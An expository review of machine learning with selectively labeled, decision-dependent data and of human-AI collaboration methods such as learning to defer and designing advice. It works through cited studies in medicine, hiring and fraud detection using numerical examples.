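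*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and develops a more formal approach that uses the judge assigned to a case as an instrumental variable. The assignment changes a defendant's chance of release but should not otherwise affect whether they return. Comparing judges can then provide information about the people whom only lenient judges release. In the example, the failure rate rises from 14/80 = 17.5% for the strict judge to 18/90 = 20% for the lenient one. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 22.5% for a judge who released all 100. This extrapolation becomes less reliable the further the most lenient judge is from releasing everyone.

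### A heart-attack model that ranked patients backwards

In medicine, doctors often decide whose disease status gets recorded by deciding whom to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies models that detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the condition show clearly on an ECG, but others can occur with a normal one. Confirming the diagnosis requires an invasive examination of the arteries, and doctors choose patients for it partly based on symptoms and blood tests that are not included in the models' input.

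A hypothetical group of 2,000 patients shows what can go wrong. Half have a normal ECG and half an abnormal one. In each half, 100 patients have a form of a disease that doesn't show on an ECG. Another 200 patients with abnormal ECGs have a form that does. Doctors test 90% of everyone with an abnormal ECG. When the ECG is normal, they decide based on symptoms, testing 90 of the 100 ill patients but only 30 of the 900 healthy ones.

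| ECG | Ill, all patients | Ill, tested patients | Ill, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 120 (75%) | 10 of 880 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

A model trained on tested patients correctly learns that those with normal ECGs are more likely to be ill, because doctors tested them only when something else looked wrong. But the same model ranks untested patients in the wrong order.

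Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in data from an academic hospital's emergency department. They adapted three existing ECG models to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass operation within 10 days, using 2,437 visits in which doctors had examined the arteries. Among such patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits with neither that examination nor a stress test, and compared the scores with major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

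To study the choice of target, the researchers trained more models on data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where all 18,909 patients had undergone the invasive examination. They tested each model on held-out patients from Chongqing and on the untested patients from the emergency department.

| Condition the model learned to predict | AUC for that condition, Chongqing | AUC for cardiac events, untested patients |
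|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |

Unstable angina can occur without any change on the ECG. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of angina scores had a cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. A doctor who used these scores to decide whom to test next would start with the wrong patients. Evaluation on held-out data did not reveal this problem because, like the training data, the held-out data included only patients whom doctors had chosen to test.

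The change of outcome explains some of this reversal. Cardiac events can happen for reasons other than a missed diagnosis, and treatment can prevent them. Among the same examined emergency patients, the angina model's AUC was 0.486 for stents and bypasses but 0.402 for cardiac events. It was lower still among untested patients, at 0.310.

Schubert and colleagues also tried weighting in a simulation where 70% of cases were invisible on the ECG and doctors relied heavily on an extra clinical sign. The uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.378 among untested patients. Weighting by the probability of testing given the ECG alone left the AUC at 0.378, since tested patients with a normal ECG were still an unusual group. Weighting by the true probability, which also depended on the clinical sign, raised it to 0.638. Training only on the visible form of the disease gave the same AUC without weights,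 but this requires labels that distinguish the two forms.

### Staying accurate while doing harm

Once a hospital starts using a model, the model's advice influences the outcomes the hospital records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can then appear to improve because it is harming patients.

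One example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has been treating everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only those with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients needed it most.

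Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital treats those with a predicted survival above 50%.

| | Slow-growing: survive six months | Fast-growing: survive six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

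Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. They also assume that the model divides patients into two groups and the new policy treats only one of them. Only one group's treatment changes, so any change in AUC comes from that group.

| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
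|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | harm | benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | benefit | harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | benefit | harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | harm | benefit |

The last row covers a common use of risk scores, which is choosing patients for treatment. If a hospital starts giving an effective drug to high-risk patients, fewer of them fall ill, so their illness rate moves closer to that of low-risk patients and the model's AUC falls. A manager who withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would end a successful programme.

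Calibration is also an unreliable guide to whether a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if treatment did not change for any group or had no effect where it did change, which means the model made no difference to patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. A calibration check would detect this change, but it would also detect a change if the model had saved 20 lives, so the hospital still has to look at whether patients are doing better or worse.

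These results cover a simple case in which the score automatically determines treatment. If the model only advised doctors, they might notice that certain patients respond well to radiotherapy and keep treating them, which would limit the harm. The proof also does not cover past policies under which treatment already varied between patients, as it does under most policies. Simulations with realistic treatment effects still produced harmful models, though, and in some the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend building models that predict outcomes under a specified treatment, and running randomised trials to test whether a model helps.

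The harm can also become permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure below that level, they no longer receive ECMO, and their survival may get worse. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital's data would not show it, because following the model's advice would have eliminated overlap, leaving no recent cases of such patients on ECMO.

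### Asking language models to write the code

Analysts increasingly use language models to build predictive models, and they often accept the language models' choices. In an Anthropic experiment cited in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), expert analysts followed their AI agents' randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices, such as which outcome measure to use and which population to study. Zhang and Coston therefore tested whether language models correct for decision dependence without being told to.

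Researchers asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for three prediction tasks. In child welfare, the target was the risk that a child would be referred to a hotline again within six months if the hotline did not investigate. In healthcare, it was the cost of a patient's care without a care-management programme, although cost is a flawed proxy for need. In employment, it was a jobseeker's earnings without a training programme. The basic prompt described the setting and the data and named the outcome to predict, but did not explain that past decisions had affected that outcome. Other prompts added varying amounts of guidance. Code counted as correct if it fitted the predictor only on untreated cases, used inverse-propensity weights, or included the past decision as an input and set it to "untreated" when making predictions.

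| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the intervention and the intended use | six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the intervention and the intended use | five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
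| Target, assumption and procedure | five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models can evidently make the correction, since a description in ordinary language was enough to prompt it. Without that description, they often left the problem in the code and only mentioned it in the explanation. This happened in 57% of their child-welfare responses (86 of 150), and 63 of those 86 included a warning that the code did not estimate the outcome without intervention. An analyst would have to read the explanation carefully, not just run the code, to know to ask for a different model.

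Claude Fable 5.1 corrected for past decisions in all 30 of its unguided responses on employment but in only 7 of 30 on child welfare. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 30 on employment and 24 of 30 on child welfare. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because the dataset is famous in causal inference research, so the models may have seen similar analyses in training.

The error in the healthcare result, which looks the worst, may have been small in practice. Only about 0.9% of the records came from patients in the programme, so leaving them in the training data would barely change the average prediction, although it could matter more for kinds of patient who often enrolled. The study scored the method without running the code, so it does not show how far off the predictions were. Another language model did the scoring, but it agreed with one of the researchers on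 104 of 105 responses in the main validation sample when judging whether the newer models' code was correct.

Correct code also depends on ignorability and overlap, which the language models' responses seldom mentioned. When a prompt specified only the procedure, 21% of the newer models' correct responses included a relevant assumption, compared with 2% of the older models'. This omission could be serious in child welfare, where a hotline worker may decide to investigate because of something the caller says that never enters the database. A model fitted only on the uninvestigated cases will then underestimate the risk to children with similar records.

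## How can a system learn which cases to hand to a person?

With deferral, the person gets no advice on the cases the model hands over, so every joint decision is either the model's answer or the person's own. A developer with a record of people's unaided decisions can therefore score the joint decisions without modeling how people respond to advice, which makes deferral the easiest arrangement to train with supervised learning.

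### The deferral loss

Let m(x) be the model's answer and h the person's unaided decision. The router is a function r(x) that equals 1 if the system hands the case to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. The deferral loss is the share of joint decisions that are wrong:

E[1(m(x) ≠ y)·1(r(x) = 0) + 1(h ≠ y)·1(r(x) = 1)]

The first part counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's errors on the cases it hands over. Each training example needs the record x, the correct label y and the person's answer h.

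Among cases with the same record, the model would be wrong with probability 1 − P(m(x) = y | x) and the person with probability 1 − P(h = y | x). The loss is smallest when the router picks the lower of the two every time, so the ideal rule is to defer when

P(h = y | x) > P(m(x) = y | x)

If the person's time is worth c errors per case, the left side must exceed the right by at least c.

A model can be confident and still have good reason to defer. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients of two kinds:

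| Kind of case | Patients | Model right | Clinician right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100 | 90 | 98 | clinician |
| Unusual | 100 | 60 | 50 | model |

If the system hands over the cases where the model is least sure, the clinician receives the unusual ones, and the total is 90 + 50 = 140 correct decisions, fewer than the 150 the model would get alone. The ideal rule sends the clinician the routine cases, where the model is 90% sure, and gets 98 + 60 = 158. Older methods, known as learning with a reject option, put a fixed penalty on every deferral, so they defer based only on the model's confidence and don't account for the clinician's accuracy on each type of case.

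Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a person needs additional information to beat the best possible model, because that model already makes full use of the record. The router cannot see that information either. Suppose the model is right for 80% of patients with the same record, whether or not they have a sign that only the clinician can see. Half of them have the sign, and the clinician is right for 98% of those and 56% of the others. The clinician's average is 77%, so the router leaves all of these patients to the model and the system is right for 80%. Handing over only the patients with the sign would raise this to 89%, but the router cannot learn to identify them from the record.

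### Training the model and the router together

A developer could train the model for accuracy first and then add a router, but this can waste what a simple model is able to learn. Suppose that a raised marker indicates health in 60 older patients and illness in 40 younger ones. The model is so simple that it must apply the same rule for the marker to everyone, but the router can use a patient's age. The clinician is right about all the older patients and half the younger ones.

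| | Model's rule | Model alone | Best division of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first, then a router | raised means healthy | 60 correct | 80 correct |
| Model and router together | raised means ill | 40 correct | 100 correct |

Accuracy training fits the model to the older patients, the larger group, whom the clinician could already diagnose. Joint training fits it to the younger patients and hands the older ones to the clinician. Joint training helps here only because the model can't use age and the marker together. A model that could would get all 100 right by itself.

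Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained the two parts together on real human answers. In one of their methods, the router's output q(x) can take any value between 0 and 1 during training, and the loss is

ℓ(y, q(x)·h + (1 − q(x))·m(x)) + c·q(x)

Here m(x) gives the model's probabilities for the possible answers, h assigns probability 1 to the person's answer, and c is the cost of asking. If q(x) is 0.9, the model supplies only a tenth of the blended answer, so improving the model on that case barely reduces the loss. After training, the router's output becomes a yes-or-no choice about whether to ask the person.

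Their other method estimates the value of information. It predicts the label, the person's answer, and the probable label given that answer, then asks the person when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of asking. Unlike pure deferral, it can combine the person's answer with the record before deciding.

Wilder and colleagues compared joint training with training the parts separately on two tasks. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes; one volunteer's answer served as h and the consensus of more than 30 as y. In CAMELYON16, pathologists look for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes; h came from a panel working under time pressure and y from an expert with unlimited time. The table shows how much joint training of the value-of-information method reduced total loss (errors plus a penalty for asking the person) over a range of penalties.

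| Task | Size of model | Average reduction | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | one layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| CAMELYON16 | one layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| CAMELYON16 | two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |

As in the example with the marker, the simplest models gained the most from joint training. It also helped more when some errors mattered more than others. With missed cancers counted double, it cut the loss by up to 10% in a comparison that had been a tie when all errors counted equally.

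On the cancer task, the gain came from the 10% of slides where people made over 68% of their errors. On those slides, the separately trained model had an error rate of 29%, while the jointly trained one made no errors. The jointly trained model made more errors on slides that people almost always read correctly, but the overall loss still fell by about 2%. Only 127 slides in CAMELYON16 had panel answers, so the perfect score covers about 13 slides, and several of the differences on this task could be due to chance.

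### What the surrogate loss guarantees

Like a plain count of errors, the deferral loss needs a smoother surrogate. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more class. An ordinary classifier gets an extra output, and all its outputs are positive and add up to 1. If p_y is the output for the true label and p_⊥ the output for deferring, the loss on one example is

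−log p_y − 1(h = y)·log p_⊥

A higher output for the true label always reduces the loss. A higher output for deferring, p_⊥, also reduces it, but only when the person was right. The system defers if p_⊥ is the largest output.

For a given record, the outputs that minimise the average loss are

p_y = P(y | x) / (1 + P(h = y | x)) for each label y, and p_⊥ = P(h = y | x) / (1 + P(h = y | x))

where P(h = y | x) is the person's chance of being right. All the outputs have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as applying the ideal rule. For the routine patients above, with probabilities of 90% and 10% for the two diagnoses and a clinician who is right 98% of the time, the outputs are about 0.45, 0.05 and 0.49, and the system defers. For the unusual patients they are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the model decides.

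Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is convex in the classifier's scores and consistent, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions gives the ideal model and the ideal router. In practice, however, developers search a limited family of functions with limited data. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, a simpler method is also consistent. In this method, developers train one model to predict the label and another to predict whether the person will be right, then compare the two models' confidence.

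Any practical advantage therefore has to be shown by experiment. One experiment used an image task and a simulated expert who knew five of ten classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images, the system trained with the surrogate loss reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the two separate models. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the difference partly to training one network instead of two. With the full training set, the average advantage across ten versions of the expert was about one percentage point.

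However, in 200 trials on artificial data with linear models too simple for the task, the loss written above did no better than separate training. A modified version, which ignores the true label wherever the person was right, beat separate training by 6.4 points on average. This change lets the model concentrate on the person's mistakes, but the consistency proof covers only the original loss.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes the gap more formally. Minimising this kind of loss may not find a model and a router that make no errors together with the person, even if the allowed functions include such a pair. Later researchers have designed losses that avoid this problem, including some for training the router after the model.

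Consistency also guarantees little about how quickly the errors disappear. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) give a bound for choosing among fixed decision-makers with a similar loss. If the largest possible penalty for a decision is 1 and training ends within u of the lowest achievable surrogate loss, the average penalty is at most 2√u above that of the best decisions. A gap of 0.01 allows an excess of 0.2, or 20 extra errors per 100 cases. The gap must shrink to 0.0001 before the bound falls to two extra errors per 100. Actual results may be much better than the bound, but Montreuil and colleagues also cite recent work in which consistent losses of this kind fit the data poorly.

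### Too few human answers

All of these methods use a person's answer on every training case, and few organisations have these answers. The missing ones can be predicted. Computing the surrogate loss requires knowing only whether the person was right, so Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict this, using 5,000 images with human labels, and applied it to another 50,000 images without human labels. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for separate training and 95.2% for the simulated annotator alone. It also handed over 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the separately trained system, so part of the improvement came from using more human time. The method assumes that the labelled images are typical and that human errors can be predicted from an image's features.

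Organisations with several staff often have only one person's answer per case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses such records to train a single model that predicts whether a particular person will be right about a case. The person's identity is one of its inputs, so it can learn what colleagues have in common and still make a separate prediction for each. Another model predicts the outcome in the usual way. Training weights each case by the cost of getting it wrong. In the main fraud scenario, rejecting a legitimate bank-account application cost 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudulent one.

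The ideal rule ignores workload, and it would send everything to one excellent analyst. Even choosing the best available person for each case in turn can go wrong. Suppose two analysts have time for one case each, with these chances of being right:

| | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 95% | 90% |
| Case B | 90% | 60% |

Giving case A to the better analyst leaves case B to Analyst 2, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the two cases raises this to 1.80. Alves and colleagues therefore use an optimiser to assign a whole batch of cases at once, and each person's workload limit can change from day to day without retraining.

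They tested the method with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, each with about 2,900 past answers, and report that it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. The simulation assigned past alerts to analysts at random. In a real office, a manager might give the hardest cases to the best analyst based on signs that aren't in the database. That analyst would then make many errors on cases that look ordinary in the data, and the model would underestimate the analyst's accuracy.

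Alves and colleagues also object to joint training because a model that learns to neglect the cases it hands over will do badly on them if staff are away and it has to decide. In the example with the marker, the jointly trained model would get 40 patients right without the clinician, compared with 60 for the accuracy-trained model.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, consider records that contain no correct answer, only the action someone took and how well it turned out. Let a be the action, v its reward, π(a | x) the model's probability of choosing it and π₀(a | x) the probability that people chose it. They choose the model and the router to maximise the average of

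r(x)·(v − c) + (1 − r(x))·v·π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)

People took the recorded actions, so the first part uses the rewards they obtained, minus the cost of their time. The second part estimates what the model would have obtained, using the same inverse-propensity weights that correct for past treatment decisions.

For example, suppose 100 patients have the same record. Doctors gave drug A to 80 of them, and 48 recovered. They gave drug B to the other 20, and 16 recovered. Leaving such patients to the doctors therefore gives 64 recoveries. A model that always chose B would get an estimated 16/0.2 = 80 recoveries, so the system should let the model decide for these patients. But if the doctors gave B only to patients who looked likely to respond to it, the estimate is too high.

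Gao and colleagues assume ignorability, which rules out one of the main reasons to defer, namely that a person may know something relevant that the record lacks. Under this assumption, a person can do better than the model only where the model makes poor use of the record.

Their experiments turned classification datasets into decision problems by revealing only whether the chosen answer was correct. On text labelled by five crowd workers, with no charge for human time, the workers alone and a jointly trained system each earned a total reward of 250.3, while the model alone earned 231.2. When the router could also choose which worker to ask, the reward rose to 270.4, and it never chose the worker who was right only 64% of the time. At a charge of 0.3 per human answer, neither version beat the model alone. On an image dataset, joint training beat separate training 79.2 to 77.1 with a very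 small model, but only 86.4 to 86.3 with a larger one.

New staff have no past answers. The methods L2D-Pop and EA-L2D can defer to people who were not in the training data. L2D-Pop adapts to each new person from a small set of their answers, while EA-L2D starts from a general statistical model of expertise. In *L2CU*, Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026) address the same problem for a system that combines two answers instead of choosing one. They group past annotators by their typical mistakes, such as confusing horses with deer, and train a model for each group. A newcomer labels a small set of images with known answers (200 in the main image tests), and the system picks the closest group. It turns away anyone who does better on those images than its base model does.

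In a test with 2,022 newcomers, people alone were right 94.0% of the time, the model alone 97.1% and the combination 99.3%. The method assumes that newcomers come from the same population as earlier annotators and that a person's mistakes depend only on the true class of the image. The second assumption held automatically in the test, because Pitawela and colleagues simulated each newcomer's answers from that person's rate of confusing one class with another. A simulated person mislabels a clear photograph of a horse as often as a blurred one. Real people are more likely to mislabel the blurred one, and the model may mislabel it too, so combining them would probably improve accuracy less in practice.

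### The no-free-lunch theorem

Asking the person and the model how sure they are can't reliably replace joint data if a fixed rule combines their answers, such as by following the more confident of the two or averaging their probabilities. The theorem by Peng and colleagues shows that every such rule will sometimes give fewer correct yes-or-no answers than the less accurate of the two, even when both are calibrated, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

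The one useful exception is that the rule can safely switch to another forecaster when that forecaster is completely certain. If the usual forecaster says exactly 50%, the rule must also break the tie the same way every time. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a forecaster who is right in 95% of the cases where it is 95% sure may be right much less often when the usual forecaster disagrees.

The proof constructs a counterexample for any rule that does not always follow the same forecaster. Such a rule must overrule each forecaster at some point. For each forecaster, there is then a population in which overruling that forecaster is a mistake, everyone is calibrated, and every other forecaster is at least as accurate as the rule. Mixing these populations in equal parts gives a population in which the rule is less accurate than every forecaster.

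The earlier example of 240 patients with two calibrated forecasters shows what would help. The 60 ill patients each had one forecast of 60% and one of 30%, while every other patient had at least one forecast of 0%.

| Rule | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Follow whichever forecaster is more confident | 180 |
| Always follow the model | 190 |
| Follow the model unless the clinician is certain | 210 |
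| Diagnose illness only when one says 60% and the other 30% | 240 |

The third rule uses the theorem's exception and is safe for any calibrated forecasters. The fourth is perfect here, but it needs the clinician to assess all 240 patients, so it saves none of the time that deferral would. Also, a hospital could discover the fourth rule only from records that contain both forecasts and the outcome for the same patients. Learning to defer avoids the theorem's limit in the same way, by using joint records from the population where the system will work.

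The theorem does not extend to every measure of success. Under squared error, for instance, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worst forecaster.

### When only the hard cases arrive

Most training records show how people decided an ordinary mix of cases. Once the router is running, people see only the cases it sends them. The deferral loss assumes that they will decide these cases as they did before, so it captures what McLaughlin and Spiess call the triage effect but leaves out any change in behaviour. Gao and colleagues defend this assumption because people in such a system do not, they argue, interact with the model, but the model still changes people's work by selecting their cases.

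Suppose a radiologist used to read 1,000 scans, and the router now hands over only the 200 hardest. In the old records, the radiologist was right about 140 of these and the model about 130, so deferral looks worthwhile. If reading only hard scans is tiring and the radiologist's accuracy on them falls to 60%, the radiologist gets 120 right, and letting the model decide would have been better. If the time saved on the other 800 scans raises accuracy to 80%, the radiologist gets 160 right, and the old records understate the benefit of deferral.

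The mix of diagnoses changes as well. If 50 of the 1,000 scans show disease and 40 of those are among the hardest 200, the share of scans with disease that the radiologist sees rises from 5% to 20%. A radiologist who still expects disease to be rare may miss more of it, while one who adjusts may raise more false alarms than the old records suggest.

An organisation can reduce this uncertainty by collecting human answers after a filter is in place. The fraud records in the study by Alves and colleagues were collected this way, with an earlier model selecting the applications that analysts reviewed. But the study's simulated analysts had a fixed chance of error on each application, whatever else was in their queue, so its results cannot show how real analysts would respond to a different selection.

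## How is supervised learning used as an intermediate step?

A developer can train a system that defers to people using only their unaided decisions and the correct answers. Designing advice also requires knowing how people will respond to it, and no dataset covers every version of the advice. Developers therefore tend to split the problem into prediction tasks that have labels, train a supervised model for each, and use the models together to choose the advice.

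### The stages

| Stage | What it produces | Labels | Source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | how a case is likely to turn out | recorded outcomes | past records |
| Model of unaided error | how likely the person is to be wrong without help | whether past unaided decisions were right | past records with both decisions and outcomes |
| Response model | what the person is likely to do after seeing some advice | decisions people made after seeing advice | a pilot or an experiment |
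| Choice of advice | the message with the best expected joint decision | none | the three models above |
| Use | new decisions and outcomes for retraining | none | logs of the running system |

The first three stages are ordinary supervised learning. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) follows this plan in three phases.

First, the developers record people's decisions, their confidence in each one, and when they accept advice. Then they fit a response model that estimates p̂, the probability that a person accepts a recommendation contradicting their initial decision. Finally, an algorithm uses the records, the outcomes, people's decisions and p̂ to learn when to advise and what to recommend.

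*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) uses the same kind of estimate to calculate an expected team loss. If the advice ŷ contradicts the person's decision h, then, leaving aside the cost of giving advice,

expected loss = p̂ × (loss from ŷ) + (1 − p̂) × (loss from h)

Giving advice reduces the loss by p̂ × (loss from h − loss from ŷ) compared with giving none. Suppose that when the model and the person disagree on a yes-or-no question, the model is right 80% of the time and the person 20%. If people accept 30% of such advice, it prevents 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 100 = 18 errors per 100 cases. If the interruptions do as much harm as 20 errors per 100 cases, the system should not give the advice. If people accepted 50% of it, the same advice would prevent 30 errors per 100 cases and be worth giving.

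People may follow a recommendation only in part, so treating each response as a yes or a no is an assumption. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses a probability distribution P(a | r, x) over the action a that a person takes, given the recommendation r and the situation x. For example, a driver whose car recommends a certain acceleration may choose a gentler one. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that nearly a fifth of participants did not revise their portfolios after seeing the advice. The others moved only part of the way towards it and also made changes unrelated to it.

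Vodrahalli and colleagues used a model of how people respond to advice, in which people can move their answers part of the way toward it. They fitted the model to answers that people gave before and after seeing advice, then used it to search for a way of presenting the advice that would improve the final answers. Their datasets were too small to train an AI, so the "AI advice" was the average answer of earlier participants.

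### Learning from mistakes

Before launch, nobody has seen the advice, so there is nothing to fit a response model to. McLaughlin and Spiess work out what a developer can do at that point with an assumption in its place. Their supervised target is the person's mistake. For a hiring decision, the developer trains three classifiers on unaided decisions:

- m₁(x), the probability that a decision to hire was a mistake
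- m₀(x), the probability that a decision to reject was a mistake
- h(x), the probability that the person hires

The assumption is that people are at least κ times as likely to comply with advice when their unaided decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. At κ = 1, compliance may be unrelated to mistakes. A larger κ means that people use what they know to accept good advice and ignore bad advice. Besides monotonicity, McLaughlin and Spiess assume that when people ignore the advice or receive none, they decide at least as well on average as they would without the system.

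The rule picks the recommendation with the best guaranteed result under these assumptions. If both kinds of error cost the same, it works as follows:

1. Advice against hiring is worthwhile if m₁(x) ≥ 1/(1 + κ).
2. Advice to hire is worthwhile if m₀(x) ≥ 1/(1 + κ).
3. If neither is worthwhile, the system makes no recommendation.
4. If both are, the system advises against hiring when h(x)·[(1 + κ)m₁(x) − 1] is larger than (1 − h(x))·[(1 + κ)m₀(x) − 1], and otherwise advises hiring.

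McLaughlin and Spiess apply the rule to the control arm of their hiring experiment, where subjects had no advice.

| Personality type | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants hired | 67% | 68% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| Mistakes among those hired | 43% | 7% | 8% | 0% | 36% |
| Mistakes among those rejected | 6% | 52% | 58% | 100% | 53% |

With these figures, the rule gives different advice for different values of κ:

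| κ | Threshold | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Matching algorithm in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | none | none | hire | none | none |
| 1 | 50% | none | hire | hire | hire | none |
| 2 | 33% | don't hire | hire | hire | hire | predictive |
| 5 | 17% | don't hire | hire | hire | don't hire | complementary |

The advice on type A changes when κ is about 1.3, and the advice on type E changes when κ is about 4.1. McLaughlin and Spiess report the same sequence of changes.

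Type E shows why κ matters. Of 1,000 such applicants, unaided subjects would hire 670, of whom 241 are bad, and reject 330, of whom 175 are good. Suppose people follow the advice whenever their own decision would have been wrong, and one time in κ when it would have been right. The number of correct decisions then changes as follows:

| κ | Advice: hire | Advice: don't hire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | −188 |
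| 2 | +97 | +27 |
| 5 | +144 | +155 |

Advising "don't hire" could correct more mistakes (241 compared with 175), but it could also reverse 429 correct decisions to hire. It is the better advice only if people ignore it for most of the good applicants.

The control data are the same in every row, and they contain no information about κ because nobody in that arm received advice. The choice between the predictive algorithm and the complementary one, which did better in the experiment, therefore depends on an assumption about how people respond to advice. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that they could not have known from the baseline data alone which would do better. A high κ was plausible in their game because subjects knew that every engineer was good, so they could safely ignore advice to reject one. A hospital would need its own reasons to believe that its clinicians override advice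 in the right cases.

The method also requires data on how rejected applicants would have performed, which the experimenters had but most firms don't. A firm that observes only the people it hired can estimate m₁ but not m₀. At κ = 2, it would see that 36% of type-E hires were mistakes, which is above the 33% threshold, and advise against hiring type-E applicants. It would miss the stronger case for hiring them, which depends on how the rejected applicants would have performed.

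### Choosing advice from a randomised trial

Instead of making an assumption about κ, a developer can collect data by randomly assigning several advice policies, then choose the recommendation from the policy that did best for each kind of case. McLaughlin and Spiess do this with the five arms of their experiment and get the triage algorithm, which recommends rejecting type A and hiring types D and E, and makes no recommendation on types B and C.

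This approach assumes that people respond to a recommendation in the same way whatever else the policy recommends. If they do, the chosen policy should, apart from chance, do at least as well as every policy in the trial. But subjects made 78.8% of decisions correctly with the triage algorithm and 81.6% with the complementary one. Chance may have affected the choice for some types. Another possible explanation is that people's response to a message depends on the policy behind it. In that case, a developer cannot safely assemble a new policy from the best pieces of old ones.

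### Training through a stand-in for the person

Five personality types and three messages allow a developer to compare every option. A chart or a picture can vary in countless ways, so a developer needs a more efficient search. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, train a neural network to produce the display itself. Let θ be the network's parameters, z the numbers that determine the display, and a the person's decision. Training by gradients requires the effect of a small change in θ on the loss:

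dℓ/dθ = (∂ℓ/∂a) × (∂a/∂z) × (∂z/∂θ)

The middle factor is how a small change in the display would change the decision. A developer cannot calculate this for a real person, so Hilgard and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network that imitates the person. Training repeats four steps:

1. Use the current display network to turn a sample of cases into displays, show them to people and record their decisions.
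2. Train the stand-in to predict those decisions from z. The labels are people's decisions.
3. Hold the stand-in fixed and adjust the display network so that the stand-in's decisions are correct more often. The labels are the true outcomes.
4. Return to step 1 with the new displays.

Steps 2 and 3 are both supervised learning. The stand-in does not have to match people exactly, as long as its gradients lead to displays that improve people's decisions.

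In the first experiment, 12 computer science students looked at flat scatterplots of three-dimensional clouds of points. Seen from the right direction, each cloud formed an X or an O. The students were right 68% of the time in the first round of the test phase and 91% in the fifth, when three quarters of them made no errors. They never received predictions or feedback, and completing the training phase first had improved their first-round accuracy by only about three percentage points, so the gain came mainly from better views. A machine classifier could tell every X from every O using one of the starting views, but people could not make sense of that view. A representation can therefore contain all the information needed for a perfect prediction and still be useless to the person deciding.

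The second experiment used real loan records and about 5,000 decisions by online workers. The display was the face of a computer-generated assistant, whose expression the network controlled through nine numbers. Nobody told the workers what the expressions meant.

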